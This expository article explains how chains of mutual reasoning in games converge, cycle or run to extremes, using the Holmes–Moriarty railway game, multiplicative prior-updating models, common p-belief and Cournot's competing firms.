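# Reasoning about each other's reasoning in games: when repeated steps converge and when they oscillate

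## What happens when each player reasons about the other's reasoning?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The decision-makers, called players, can be people, firms, animals or computer programs. To choose well, a player has to predict what the others will do. The others are also predicting that player, and a prediction that ignores this can be badly wrong. But a player who takes the others' predictions into account must then consider that they may be doing the same, and so on. Economists and mathematicians have studied this regress for about a century. Some chains of such reasoning settle on an answer, while others cycle or move to an extreme.

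The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this problem in a 1928 book on economic forecasting, and *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form* (Schipper and Zhou, 2024) treats the passage as an early statement of the idea. Morgenstern took the story from Arthur Conan Doyle. Sherlock Holmes leaves Victoria Station in London on the train to Dover, where he can escape to the Continent. His enemy Moriarty, who means to kill him, has seen him on the train and can follow in a faster one. The only stop on the way is Canterbury. If Holmes expects Moriarty to race to Dover, he should get out at Canterbury. If Moriarty foresees that, he should go to Canterbury as well, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, which Moriarty may also foresee. Each station is the right choice for Holmes only if Moriarty expects him to choose the other. Morgenstern thought that this reasoning might leave both men unable to act,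 or that the man with the weaker mind would surrender at Victoria Station.

### The railway journey as a game

Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann assigned numbers to the story's possible outcomes in their 1944 book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Carter (1988) reprints their table in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Each entry is Moriarty's payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for him. Holmes's payoff is the same number with the opposite sign.

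| | Holmes gets out at Dover | Holmes gets out at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| **Moriarty goes to Dover** | 100 | 0 |
| **Moriarty goes to Canterbury** | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty gets 100 if the two men meet, loses 50 if Holmes reaches the Continent, and gets 0 if Holmes escapes at Canterbury but remains in England. In mathematics, a game consists only of a list of players, the actions open to each, and a payoff for every combination of actions.

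Suppose Moriarty thinks Holmes is equally likely to get out at Dover or Canterbury. Going to Dover is then worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 to Moriarty, and going to Canterbury is worth 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 100 = 25. These probability-weighted averages are *expected payoffs*. A player's *best response* to a belief about what the others will do is the action with the highest expected payoff given that belief, so Moriarty's best response is Dover. If he thought Holmes had only a 30% chance of getting out at Dover, the expected payoffs would be 30 for Dover and 55 for Canterbury, and his best response would be Canterbury.

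A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each of a player's actions. Suppose Holmes gets out at Dover with probability 0.4 and at Canterbury with probability 0.6. Dover is then worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 to Moriarty, and Canterbury is worth 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 100 = 40, so he is indifferent between them. By the same calculation, Holmes is indifferent when Moriarty goes to Dover with probability 0.6. These mixed strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. In *The Nash equilibrium*, Holt and Roth (2004) test for one by asking whether anyone would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. If Holmes announced "Canterbury", either he or Moriarty would want to reconsider, but neither would if Holmes announced a 40/60 lottery between Dover and Canterbury and Moriarty announced a 60/40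 one.

With these strategies, the two men meet and Holmes dies with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. He reaches the Continent with probability 0.16 and survives at Canterbury with probability 0.36. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked in a footnote that Holmes is "as good as" 48% dead when the train pulls out. Carter objects that Holmes will end up either dead or alive, and that the 48% describes only the odds before the journey. Carter is correct, though the footnote also works as a joke.

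Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* presents the 48% chance of death as an improvement on the 50% that Holmes would face if both men tossed fair coins. The comparison is slightly misleading. Measured in payoffs, Holmes does better with the two coins, averaging −37.5 against −40 in equilibrium. But Moriarty would have no reason to keep tossing his coin. If Holmes were equally likely to choose either station, Moriarty would go to Dover every time and average 50. The 40/60 lottery guarantees Holmes an average of at least −40, whatever Moriarty does.

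Neither man has to choose at random for this to apply. John Harsanyi showed that one player's mixed strategy can represent the other players' beliefs about what that player will do. Eric van Damme explains this interpretation in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Under this interpretation, "Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4" describes Moriarty's uncertainty about Holmes, who may already have decided.

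### Reasoning as a repeated step

This arithmetic doesn't explain how Holmes and Moriarty would arrive at 40% and 60%. To study that, it helps to break the regress into *reasoning steps*. In each step, a player uses a rule to turn expectations about the others into a response, which becomes the new expectation for the next step. A complete description needs a starting belief, a response rule, an order of revision and a stopping point.

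The starting belief about each man is 50/50, and each player's rule is to choose a best response. The players use *simultaneous revision*, in which both respond at once to each other's last position.

| Step | Moriarty | Holmes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dover | Dover | Holmes dies |
| 2 | Dover | Canterbury | Holmes survives in England |
| 3 | Canterbury | Canterbury | Holmes dies |
| 4 | Canterbury | Dover | Holmes reaches the Continent |
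| 5 | Dover | Dover | Holmes dies |

Step 5 repeats step 1, so the table repeats the same four steps forever. Schipper and Zhou get the same pattern from a different game, a variant of matching pennies (in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ). Starting from 50/50, their players also return to where they began after four steps.

The starting belief, also called level 0 in the literature, is the assumed behaviour from which the chain begins. Nobody has to behave that way, and Schipper and Zhou point out that level-0 players usually exist only in the beliefs of players who take one step. An action is rationalizable if a player could justify it by some belief about opponents whose own actions are justifiable in the same way, and so on without end. Schipper and Zhou prove that for every such action there is a starting belief that makes it a best response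 after a single step. In the railway game, both stations are rationalizable for both men. A researcher who picked the starting belief after seeing the choices could therefore explain any outcome of the game, which is why Schipper and Zhou insist on fixing it beforehand.

A player might follow a softer rule than best response, favouring the better action without always choosing it. The player might also move only part of the way towards the new answer.

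Whether players revise their choices simultaneously or in turn can determine whether those choices settle. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, both walking on the left-hand side as one of them sees it. If both step across at once, they block each other again on the right, and step back. Under *alternating revision*, where one responds after seeing the other's revision, one steps across, the other stays put, and both can pass. Holmes and Moriarty keep switching even when they take turns. Moriarty chooses Dover, so Holmes chooses Canterbury, so Moriarty chooses Canterbury, so Holmes chooses Dover, and Moriarty returns to Dover. The people in the corridor both want to get past, whereas every change that helps Holmes or Moriarty gives the other a reason to switch.

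If the steps never settle, the result depends on where each player stops. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets out at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train go by. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) quotes Holmes's comment that Moriarty failed to deduce what Holmes would deduce. In terms of the table, Holmes stopped at step 2, and Moriarty needed to reach step 3 to catch him.

In 1935 Morgenstern returned to the question of why anyone would stop at a particular step, and observed that in practice the chain of supposed reactions "breaks off comparatively soon". *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) attributes the break to players' fixed capacity for processing information. Each stage of reasoning uses up some of that capacity, players make errors along the way, and the chain ends as the capacity runs out. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta had earlier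 proposed that players weigh the gain from one more step against the effort of taking it.

A player who is able to reason further may also stop because she believes that her opponent stops early, and that thinking further would only lead her to overshoot. *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025) shows that the usual models of players who reason to a given level do not distinguish between these explanations. An experiment in which most people take two steps therefore does not show that most people are incapable of three.

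### Why an equilibrium may be out of reach

A *fixed point* is a set of expectations that a reasoning step leaves unchanged. Nash's 1950 definition of equilibrium uses this idea. Holt and Roth quote his wording, in which one set of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first set does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a set of strategies that counters itself. If Moriarty expects 40/60 from Holmes, and Holmes expects 60/40 from Moriarty, further rounds of "he thinks that I think that he thinks" give neither man a reason to change.

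Nash also proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His proof used Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which establishes that a fixed point exists but doesn't show how to reach it. In the railway game, the steps go through all four combinations of stations and never settle at the 40/60 and 60/40 lotteries.

Even players who start at the equilibrium can easily leave it. Harsanyi noted that in a mixed equilibrium each player has infinitely many best responses besides the equilibrium strategy, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable. If Holmes goes to Dover with probability 0.4, Moriarty expects 40 from any mix of the two stations, so he has no reason to prefer the equilibrium mix of 60% Dover and 40% Canterbury. If he instead estimates Holmes's probability at 0.41, Dover is worth 41 and Canterbury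 38.5, so his best response is to go to Dover with certainty. A one-point change in his estimate moves his response by forty points and restarts the cycle of best responses.

### Converging, oscillating and running to an extreme

A simpler game makes the possible outcomes easier to compare. Two players each name a number from 0 to 100. Each starts by expecting 60 from the other, and they revise at the same time using the same response rule, so a single number describes the reasoning of both. Under each of the rules below, 50 is a fixed point, meaning that a player who expects 50 answers 50.

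Reasoning *converges* when the expectations come as close as one likes to a single value and stay there. Let each player answer with the number halfway between the expectation and 50:

- 60 → 55
- 55 → 52.5
- 52.5 → 51.25

A sequence can converge while jumping from one side of its limit to the other. If each answer were half as far from 50 as the one before, but on the opposite side, the numbers would run 60, 45, 52.5, 48.75, and so on toward 50.

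Reasoning *oscillates* when the swings do not die out. Let each player answer as far below 50 as the expectation lies above it, and the reverse:

- 60 → 40
- 40 → 60
- 60 → 40

This is a *cycle* of period 2. A cycle of period *n* is a sequence of expectations that repeats every *n* steps. The cycle in the railway table has period 4.

Reasoning *runs to an extreme* when each step carries the expectations further from the fixed point, until they hit a limit or grow for ever. Let each player answer at twice the distance from 50, on the same side:

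- 60 → 70
- 70 → 90
- 90 → 100

The last answer would have been 130, but the game caps answers at 100. Both players then stay at 100 because the cap creates a fixed point there. An observer who saw only these later answers might mistake them for ordinary convergence.

These examples all have a fixed point of 50 and a starting belief of 60, and differ only in the strength and direction of the players' reactions.

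When the expectations are probabilities, they are bounded, because probabilities cannot fall below 0 and must add up to 1. Many models first compute raw scores for the actions and then convert them by *normalisation*, which means dividing non-negative scores by their sum. If Moriarty gives Dover a score of 3 and Canterbury a score of 1, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. Scores of 30 and 10 would produce the same probabilities, because only the ratio matters. If every reasoning step doubles Dover's score and leaves Canterbury's unchanged, Dover's score grows without limit, from 3 to 6 to 12 and so on. Normalisation turns this runaway growth into growing certainty, with Dover's probability rising from 0.75 to about 0.86 to about 0.92 and approaching 1.

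### Thinking before one play, and learning over many

Holmes has a single train journey to think, while two shops that compete on price can watch each other every week. The same equation may describe both cases. Applying the rule "answer halfway between the expectation and 50" three times could represent three thoughts in one minute or three weeks of trading.

Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis contains two interpretations of equilibrium. Harold Kuhn notes in the 1994 seminar that they appear in none of Nash's other publications. In one of them, rational players who know the whole game play it once. Nash argued that if a prediction of their behaviour is unique, known to the players, and gives none of them a reason to depart from it, it must be an equilibrium. Van Damme points out that this argument relies heavily on uniqueness, since many games have several equilibria.

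In the other interpretation, which Nash called "mass action", members of large populations play the game repeatedly against randomly chosen opponents. They need not be clever, because they only learn from experience which actions work well. Nash argued that if the share of the population using each action is stable, those shares form an equilibrium.

Jörgen Weibull presented a result about a broad class of processes in which people imitate successful strategies. If every strategy is present at the start and the population settles down, it settles on a Nash equilibrium. But some populations never settle. *Evolution and the Low Road to Nash*, an essay that contrasts this "low road" of adaptation with the "high road" of reasoning about beliefs, gives the example of side-blotched lizards. Orange males dominate blue ones, blue males outcompete yellow ones, and yellow males sneak past orange ones,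 so the proportions of the three keep cycling. The discussion under the essay includes a concession to one reader that such failures are no argument against convergence among highly rational players. Settling that question would require modeling the rational players directly.

A player thinking ahead about a single play receives no new facts between steps of reasoning, so nothing corrects a mistaken starting belief. In repeated play, every round supplies an observation, and a player who notices a cycle can exploit it. Holt and Roth report that people often depart from equilibrium when they first meet a game, even if they soon reach it with experience. Late rounds of an experiment are therefore poor evidence about what the same people would have worked out beforehand, which matters because many military, legal and political conflicts happen only once.

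Bao and Duffy (2016) tested the two accounts against each other in an economic experiment, reported in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*. "Eductive" learning means reasoning one's way to the equilibrium, and "adaptive" learning means adjusting to past results. The working-paper version, *Adaptive vs. eductive learning*, explains that the two kinds of learning do not always converge under the same conditions, so an experimenter can choose settings where their predictions differ. Adaptive learning better predicted whether the participants' expectations converged, but the path they took looked like a mixture of both.

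## What happens when two agents keep adjusting their priors to each other?

The response rules in the number-naming game were arbitrary, but a more natural rule comes from probability theory. Two agents, A and B, must each choose action 1 or action 2, and both want to choose the same one. Each has a *prior*, the probability with which it would choose action 1 if it knew nothing about the other agent. At each reasoning step, an agent multiplies its prior for each action by the other's current probability for that action, then scales the two products so that they sum to 1.

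Suppose A's prior for action 1 is 0.6 and B's is 0.3. A multiplies the two priors for each action, which gives 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for action 1 and 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for action 2. Dividing 0.18 by the total of 0.46 gives A a new probability of 0.39 for action 1.

Before multiplying, the agent raises the other agent's probabilities to the power *w*, a weight that sets how much the other's position counts. With w = 0 the agent ignores the other and stays at its prior, and with w = 1 it multiplies as above. The model is only an illustration, but every case has an exact solution, and it can produce convergence, cycles and runaway growth.

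The solution is easiest in *odds*, the probability of an action divided by the probability of the alternative. A probability of 0.6 corresponds to odds of 1.5. A's step is then a single multiplication: 1.5 times B's odds of 0.43 gives 0.64, which is again a probability of 0.39. Logarithms turn the multiplication into an addition. Write x and y for the current log-odds of A and B, and rA and rB for the log-odds of their priors. A reasoning step is then

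- x′ = rA + w·y
- y′ = rB + w·x

Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 0.5, and positive log-odds favour action 1. Each agent's *feedback slope*, meaning how much its response changes when its expectation changes by one unit, is simply w. (The rule is a relative of the logit response, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its expected payoff.)

### Cycles and drift at full weight

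In this example, w = 1, and both agents start at their priors and revise simultaneously. The table shows the probability of action 1 for two pairs of priors.

| Step | A (prior 0.6) | B (prior 0.4) | A (prior 0.6) | B (prior 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

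The first pair cycles forever with period 2. The second pair zigzags towards action 2, and after twenty steps A gives action 1 a probability below 2%.

Adding and subtracting the two equations explains both patterns. The sum x + y changes by rA + rB at every step, while the new difference x − y equals rA − rB minus the old difference. Priors of 0.6 and 0.4 have log-odds of 0.405 and −0.405, so the sum stays at zero and only the difference changes. With priors of 0.6 and 0.3, the sum falls by 0.44 at every step while the difference alternates between 1.25 and 0, so A's probability only partly recovers at every second step.

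B wins here because its prior is further from 0.5 than A's. B would also have won with a prior of 0.39, but the drift would have been much slower.

Exactly opposed priors also have infinitely many fixed points at w = 1. For example, if A is at 0.6 and B is at 0.5, neither moves. The agents cycle because their priors are not one of these pairs and the rule does not move them towards one.

### Smaller and larger weights

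When w is below 1, each step shrinks the larger of the two agents' distances from the fixed point, measured in log-odds, by the factor w. The step is a contraction, so the agents reach the same place from any starting belief. Substituting one equation into the other gives A's resting point:

x = (rA + w·rB) / (1 − w²)

B's is the same with the two priors exchanged. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and w = 0.5, A's probability goes from 0.600 to 0.551, 0.575, 0.563 and 0.569. It settles near 0.57 and B's settles near 0.43, so the two converge but don't agree. If they then choose independently, they match 49% of the time, slightly less often than if both had tossed coins.

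With priors of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, the same weight leaves B at almost exactly 0.30 but lowers A to 0.49, so A no longer prefers action 1.

When w is above 1, the same factor makes every distance grow. With w = 2 and both priors at 0.6, both agents go from 0.60 to 0.77, 0.94 and 0.998, so a mild shared leaning becomes near-certainty in three steps. If the priors are instead 0.6 and 0.4, A goes through 0.60, 0.40, 0.77, 0.12 and 0.99, and B's value is always 1 minus A's. Each ends up almost certain of the action that the other has just abandoned. With other priors, the sum and the difference both grow. The agents become certain of the same action if the sum is larger, and keep swapping opposite certainties if the difference is larger.

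The agents can use different weights. Whether they settle depends on the product of the two weights, so an agent with a weight of 3 and a partner with a weight of 0.2 still settle.

### When one agent wants to differ

Now let B prefer to choose the action that A does not, as Holmes did with Moriarty. B's equation becomes y′ = rB − w·x. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4 and w = 1, the steps are:

| Step | A wants to match | B wants to differ |
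|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

This is a cycle of period 4, like the one in the railway game, although here the probabilities change gradually instead of jumping between stations. On a graph of x against y, each step moves the pair a quarter of the way around the fixed point, where A is at 0.5 and B is at 0.4.

If the weight is below 1, each quarter-turn brings the agents closer to the fixed point, so they spiral inwards instead of circling it. At w = 0.5, four steps bring them back to the same side of the fixed point, sixteen times closer to it. They settle with A near 0.54 and B near 0.38. If the weight is above 1, they spiral outwards.

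### Taking turns

In the matching game, the flipping stops if the agents take turns revising. When both revise at once, A's position at step 2 depends on B's position at step 1, which depends on A's position at step 0. B's position at step 0 doesn't affect it. The agents are in effect running two separate chains of reasoning, one from each starting position, and A's probability jumps between them. Taking turns leaves only one chain, so A's probability no longer jumps.

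If A revises first, with w = 1 and priors of 0.6 and 0.4, it moves to 0.5. B combines its prior of 0.4 with A's 0.5 and stays at 0.4, so A has no reason to move again. If B revises first, B moves to 0.5 and A stays at 0.6. Taking turns therefore removes the cycle, but the order of revision determines which agent moves. With priors of 0.6 and 0.3, A falls steadily from 0.60 to 0.39, 0.29 and 0.21. The drift towards action 2 remains because taking turns does not change the sum of the priors.

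In the mismatch game, one full round of turns multiplies the distance from the fixed point by −w². The minus sign means the agents still swing from one side of the fixed point to the other. At w = 1 with B revising first, A alternates between 0.6 and 0.4 forever.

*Epistemic Modality and Coordination under Uncertainty* (Sbardolini, 2021) uses a chain of this alternating kind to explain why people say "might". Shiv and Logan are deciding whether to go to a restaurant, and neither wants to eat alone. Shiv thinks the restaurant is close and would go, while Logan thinks it is far and would stay in. Shiv says that it might be close and expects this to make Logan hesitate, so Logan's probability of going rises from 0 to 0.5. They then take turns dividing their own probability of going by the sum of both probabilities. Shiv's probability falls from 1 to 0.67 to 0.61, and Logan's from 0.5 to 0.43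 to 0.41.

Sbardolini describes the combined sequence as divergent, oscillating between about 0.4 and 0.6. That is correct for a single list that alternates between the two players' probabilities, but Shiv's own probability settles near 0.59 and Logan's near 0.41, so neither oscillates.

The rule also normalises across players, whereas A and B normalise across actions. Shiv's probability of staying in starts at 0, so applying the same division to it would keep it at 0 forever, and her two probabilities would not add up to 1. Her probability of staying in must instead be set to 1 minus her probability of going out.

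Sbardolini's conclusion that expected utility increases monotonically with the steps also needs correcting. The chance that both agents go out rises from 0 to 0.5 as soon as Logan hesitates, but further reasoning lowers it to 0.33, 0.29 and eventually 0.24. Every later step is still better than the start.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the earlier example, A and B start with priors of 0.6 and 0.4, and w = 1. After one step both priors are 0.5, and after the next A's is back at 0.6. A has learned nothing in between, so why did its prior move?

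B's position at step 1 already includes A's prior, and A multiplies by that prior again. A's log-odds at successive steps are rA, rA + rB, 2rA + rB, 2rA + 2rB, and so on. The zigzag occurs because successive steps alternate between adding rB and adding rA.

Multiplying once can be sound. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) defend this rule, which they call Upco, for learning another person's degree of belief. In one of their examples, two friends are each 60% confident that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay, not Paraguay. When they hear each other's opinion, both should move to about 69%, because each is a separate source of information and their agreement is extra evidence. Averaging would leave both at 60%.

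If the friends repeat the step, they go to 77%, then 84%, and after ten steps they are almost 99% sure, as if eleven people had independently remembered the same thing. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a smaller case of this error. One person is 80% confident of a claim and two others are 60% confident. Combining the three opinions once gives 90%. But if the two less confident people compare notes first, both rise to 69%, and the person at 80% who then multiplies by both new opinions reaches 95%. Easwaran and colleagues propose giving each of the two a weight of one half, which restores the 90%.

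A more general remedy is to divide out whatever the opinions have in common. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Pooling, Products, and Priors*, work out when multiplying opinions gives the same result as pooling the evidence behind them. Suppose two people start with uniform priors over a coin's bias, and each privately tosses it 20 times. One sees 5 heads and the other 15. Multiplying their opinions about the bias gives exactly what either would believe after seeing all 40 tosses. This works because the tosses are independent once the bias is fixed, and because the other person's prior was uniform. If it was not, one has to divide by it.

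The same division ends the loop between A and B. At step 2, A would divide its own prior out of B's new position, recover B's original 0.4, and arrive at 0.5 again. Both agents would stay at 0.5 after one exchange.

A weight below 1 corrects the double counting only roughly. At w = 0.5, A settles at 4/3 of its own prior's log-odds plus 2/3 of B's, so it counts its own opinion a third too much and B's a third too little. The two errors cancel when the priors are equal, and the friends settle at the correct 69%, but when the priors are opposed, A stops at 57% instead of 50%.

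All of this assumes that the prior summarises evidence about some fact, but it might instead be a taste. If A simply likes action 1, it will still like it after hearing from B, and it would be a mistake to leave that taste out of later steps. Models of opinion in social networks often make this assumption. In *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* (2012), each person has a fixed internal opinion and repeatedly averages it with the opinions their neighbours currently express. This averaging is a best response for someone who is penalised both for straying from their internal opinion and for differing from their neighbours. If two people have internal opinions of 0.6 and 0.4, and each gives the other's expressed opinion the same weight as their own internal one, their expressed opinions settle at 0.53 and 0.47.

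They stop there because further compromise would make each of them worse off. *Decentralized Dynamics for Finite Opinion Games* (2013) explains lasting disagreement, for instance over politics, in the same way. Averaging also keeps the feedback slope below 1 as long as the internal opinion has any weight, because the weight on others is a share of the total. The multiplicative rule doesn't limit the slope this way.

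Reusing a prior is justified when it represents a preference, but not when it represents evidence. Many real priors mix the two, and an agent that cannot separate them has no clear way to decide when to stop reusing its prior.

### Priors that cancel

*Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2019) studies two equations that look almost identical to the ones for A and B at w = 1. A teacher picks an example to convey a concept, and a learner infers the concept from the example. The learner multiplies the teacher's probability of picking that example by a prior over concepts, the teacher multiplies the learner's probability of inferring the right concept by a prior over examples, and both normalise the result.

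These priors do not accumulate. The learner normalises over concepts while holding the example fixed, so the teacher's prior for that example is a common factor in every product and cancels. The learner's prior cancels in the same way when the teacher normalises over examples. A's and B's priors do not cancel, because both are about the same two actions. Wang and colleagues prove that, with uniform priors, taking turns converges from any starting table of which examples fit which concepts, provided that every example fits some concept and every concept has some example. Models of words and meanings also normalise whole tables in this way.

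### Graded beliefs about beliefs

One can also compute an infinite hierarchy of beliefs without passing positions back and forth. Krafft, Baker and colleagues do this in *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) for a game in which two players can attempt a joint project or play safe. Both do best if conditions are good and both attempt the project, but a player who attempts it alone does badly. To attempt it, each player therefore needs to believe that conditions are good, that the other player believes this, that the other player believes that the first believes it, and so on.

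*Common p-belief* is a graded version of this requirement. It holds if the actual situation belongs to some set of possible situations, and in every situation in that set both players assign probability at least p to good conditions and at least p to being in the set. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proved in 1989 that this definition is equivalent to the infinite hierarchy.

The algorithm searches for the highest such p, starting with the set of all possible situations. It finds the weakest relevant belief that either player holds in the set, removes the situations responsible for it, checks whether the removal has weakened beliefs elsewhere, and repeats. It stops when the player in question would consider all the remaining situations impossible, and returns the level of the last set before that.

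In a small example, conditions are good on one day in four. A baker always finds out whether they are good. A butcher finds out on half of all days, and the baker cannot tell which days those are.

1. On bad days the baker gives good conditions a probability of 0, so the algorithm removes all bad days.
2. On good days when the butcher has heard nothing, the butcher gives good conditions a probability of 0.25. This is now the weakest belief, and the algorithm removes those days.
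3. Only good days when the butcher has heard remain. The baker, who doesn't know whether the butcher has heard, gives this set a probability of 0.5. Removing it would leave nothing, so the answer is 0.5.

On such a day both know that conditions are good, and the butcher also knows that both know. The common p-belief is still only 0.5, because the baker has doubts and the butcher is aware of them. This procedure cannot cycle, because the set only shrinks, and with finitely many situations the shrinking must eventually stop. It also doesn't count a prior twice, since it calculates every belief afresh from the same initial probabilities.

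Krafft and colleagues compare common p-belief with a rule that does reuse beliefs, called iterated matching. Under this rule, a player attempts the project with a probability equal to their belief that conditions are good, times the expected probability that a partner who reasons one level lower would attempt it. If both players have the same public information and are 80% confident, the rule gives 0.8 at level 0, then 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and approaches zero as the levels increase. It applies the same 20% doubt again at every level, whereas the common p-belief is 0.8.

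Krafft and colleagues tested both ideas on experiments by Kyle Thomas and colleagues, in which participants read a story about a butcher and a baker who could make hot dogs together or sell their own goods separately. The best-fitting model assumed that people attempt the project with a probability equal to the common p-belief. Strict payoff maximisation predicted behaviour that was too extreme. Iterated matching fit second best, but it failed to predict that participants would cooperate about equally often whether or not the story added one more level of knowledge about who knew what, as long as some doubt remained at a higher level. Common p-belief predicts this because it depends only on the weakest belief in the hierarchy. However, the test used only four experimental conditions, and Krafft and colleagues chose the assumed frequency of good conditions partly because it improved the fit.

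## When does repeated best response settle on one quantity or price?

The butcher and the baker chose between two actions. A firm deciding how much to produce can choose any number in a range, and so can a farmer deciding how much to plant. Economists often describe such situations with a linear equation:

outcome = c + b × (average expectation of the outcome)

Here c is a constant and b is the feedback slope. *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2024) uses this equation both for markets in which producers commit before they know the price and for a guessing game. In the game, people pick numbers from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins, so c is 0 and b is 2/3.

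The fixed point is c/(1 − b). If the average expectation is 8 above it, the outcome is 8b above it, and after k steps the distance is b^k times the starting distance. The table shows four slopes, each with a starting belief of 48 and c chosen so that the fixed point is 40.

| Slope b | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44 | 42 | 41 | 40.5 |
| −0.5 | 36 | 42 | 39 | 40.5 |
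| −1.5 | 28 | 58 | 13 | 80.5 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 58 | 67 | 80.5 |

If the slope is between 0 and 1, expectations move steadily toward the fixed point. If it is between −1 and 0, they alternate above and below the fixed point, getting closer with each step. Below −1 the swings grow, and above 1 expectations move further and further away in one direction. At exactly −1 they keep alternating and stay as far from the fixed point as they started, as in the number-naming game's cycle of period 2. At exactly 1 every step adds c, so expectations drift forever unless c is 0.

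### Complements and substitutes

The sign of b depends on how one player's action changes what the others want to do. Actions are *strategic complements* if one player doing more makes the others want to do more, and *strategic substitutes* if it makes them want to do less. The terms come from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer. Prices are often complements, because a shop whose rival charges more can usually charge more too. Outputs are usually substitutes, because a rival's extra output pushes down the price.

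The same decision can have a positive or negative b. *Dampening General Equilibrium* (Angeletos and Lian, 2022) describes an economy in which one household's spending is another's income, so households that expect others to spend more will spend more too. But if the central bank raises interest rates sharply whenever spending rises, saving becomes more attractive, and b can turn negative, meaning that households that expect others to spend more will spend less.

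The sign of b also determines whether people who stop reasoning early react too little or too much. Suppose c rises by 1 and everyone at first expects the old outcome. With b = 0.5, the outcome rises by 1 after one step and eventually by 2, so people who stop after one step react too little. With b = −0.5, the eventual rise is only 0.67, so they react too much. Angeletos and Lian note that when b is outside the range from −1 to 1, each further step makes the answer depend more on the starting belief, which the modeller has to choose.

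### Cournot's competing firms

The French mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot published the standard example of strategic substitutes in 1838. Several firms sell the same good, and each decides how much to produce without knowing what the others will do. Suppose production costs nothing and a total output of Q gives a price of 120 − Q, or zero if Q exceeds 120. A firm that expects its rivals to produce S in total expects to earn q × (120 − S − q) from producing q, so its best response is q = 60 − S/2. A monopolist, with no rivals, produces 60.

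Now suppose all the firms start from the same output and revise it at the same time, each expecting the others to repeat their last output. The table shows each firm's output.

| Step | Two firms | Three firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 60 | 37.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 0 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 41.25 | 60 | 54.4 |
| 6 | 39.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 40.3 | 60 | 60 |
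| Equilibrium | 40 | 30 | 24 |

A firm cuts its output by half a unit for each extra unit it expects from a rival. With n firms, each has n − 1 rivals, so the feedback slope is −(n − 1)/2, which is −0.5 for two firms, −1 for three and −1.5 for four. The four firms start only 4 units from equilibrium, but each swing is 1.5 times as large as the last, until the best response would be negative and the firms produce nothing instead. From then on they alternate between 0 and 60 forever. They earn nothing in this cycle, because they have nothing to sell at 0 and the price is zero at 60.

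R. D. Theocharis published the three-firm threshold in 1960. Cánovas, Puu and Ruiz point out in *The Cournot-Theocharis Problem Reconsidered* that Tord Palander had already published it in Swedish in 1939, after presenting most of the argument in 1936. Neither worked out what happens once outputs reach zero. Cánovas and colleagues prove that with five or more firms and equal costs, almost every starting point leads to the cycle between zero and the monopoly output.

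Unequal costs can stop the swings by driving some firms out of the market. In one of their examples, rescaled to the price rule above, three firms have a cost of 96 per unit and the fourth has a cost of 24. If all four start at zero output, the high-cost firms produce 12 each in the next round and nothing after that. The low-cost firm produces 48, then 30, then 48 again, and stays there as a monopolist. The price is then 72, which is below the other firms' cost, so they don't return.

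Outputs also converge when firms take turns revising, even if their costs are equal. If three firms start at 0 and revise one after another, the first moves to 60, the second to 30 and the third to 15. In the next round they move to 37.5, 33.75 and 24.4, and in the round after that to 30.9, 32.3 and 28.4, with each output approaching 30. Taking turns converges for any number of firms because each revision that changes an output raises the value of 120Q minus the square of each firm's output and minus the product of each pair of outputs. This expression has only one peak, at the equilibrium, which firms can overshoot if they revise simultaneously.

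The swings also depend on every firm making the same naive forecast. If two of the four firms produce 24 every time, only the other two still respond to each other, and they converge. *On the stability of the Cournot equilibrium* (2011) studies such mixtures, including ones where the proportions of naive and sophisticated firms change over time, and recovers Theocharis's threshold as a special case.

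### Players who start in different places

When players differ, we can replace the single slope with a matrix that records how strongly each player's response depends on each other player's action. The matrix's *eigenvalues* are the factors by which a step multiplies particular patterns of deviation from equilibrium. If all the eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value, every small deviation dies out.

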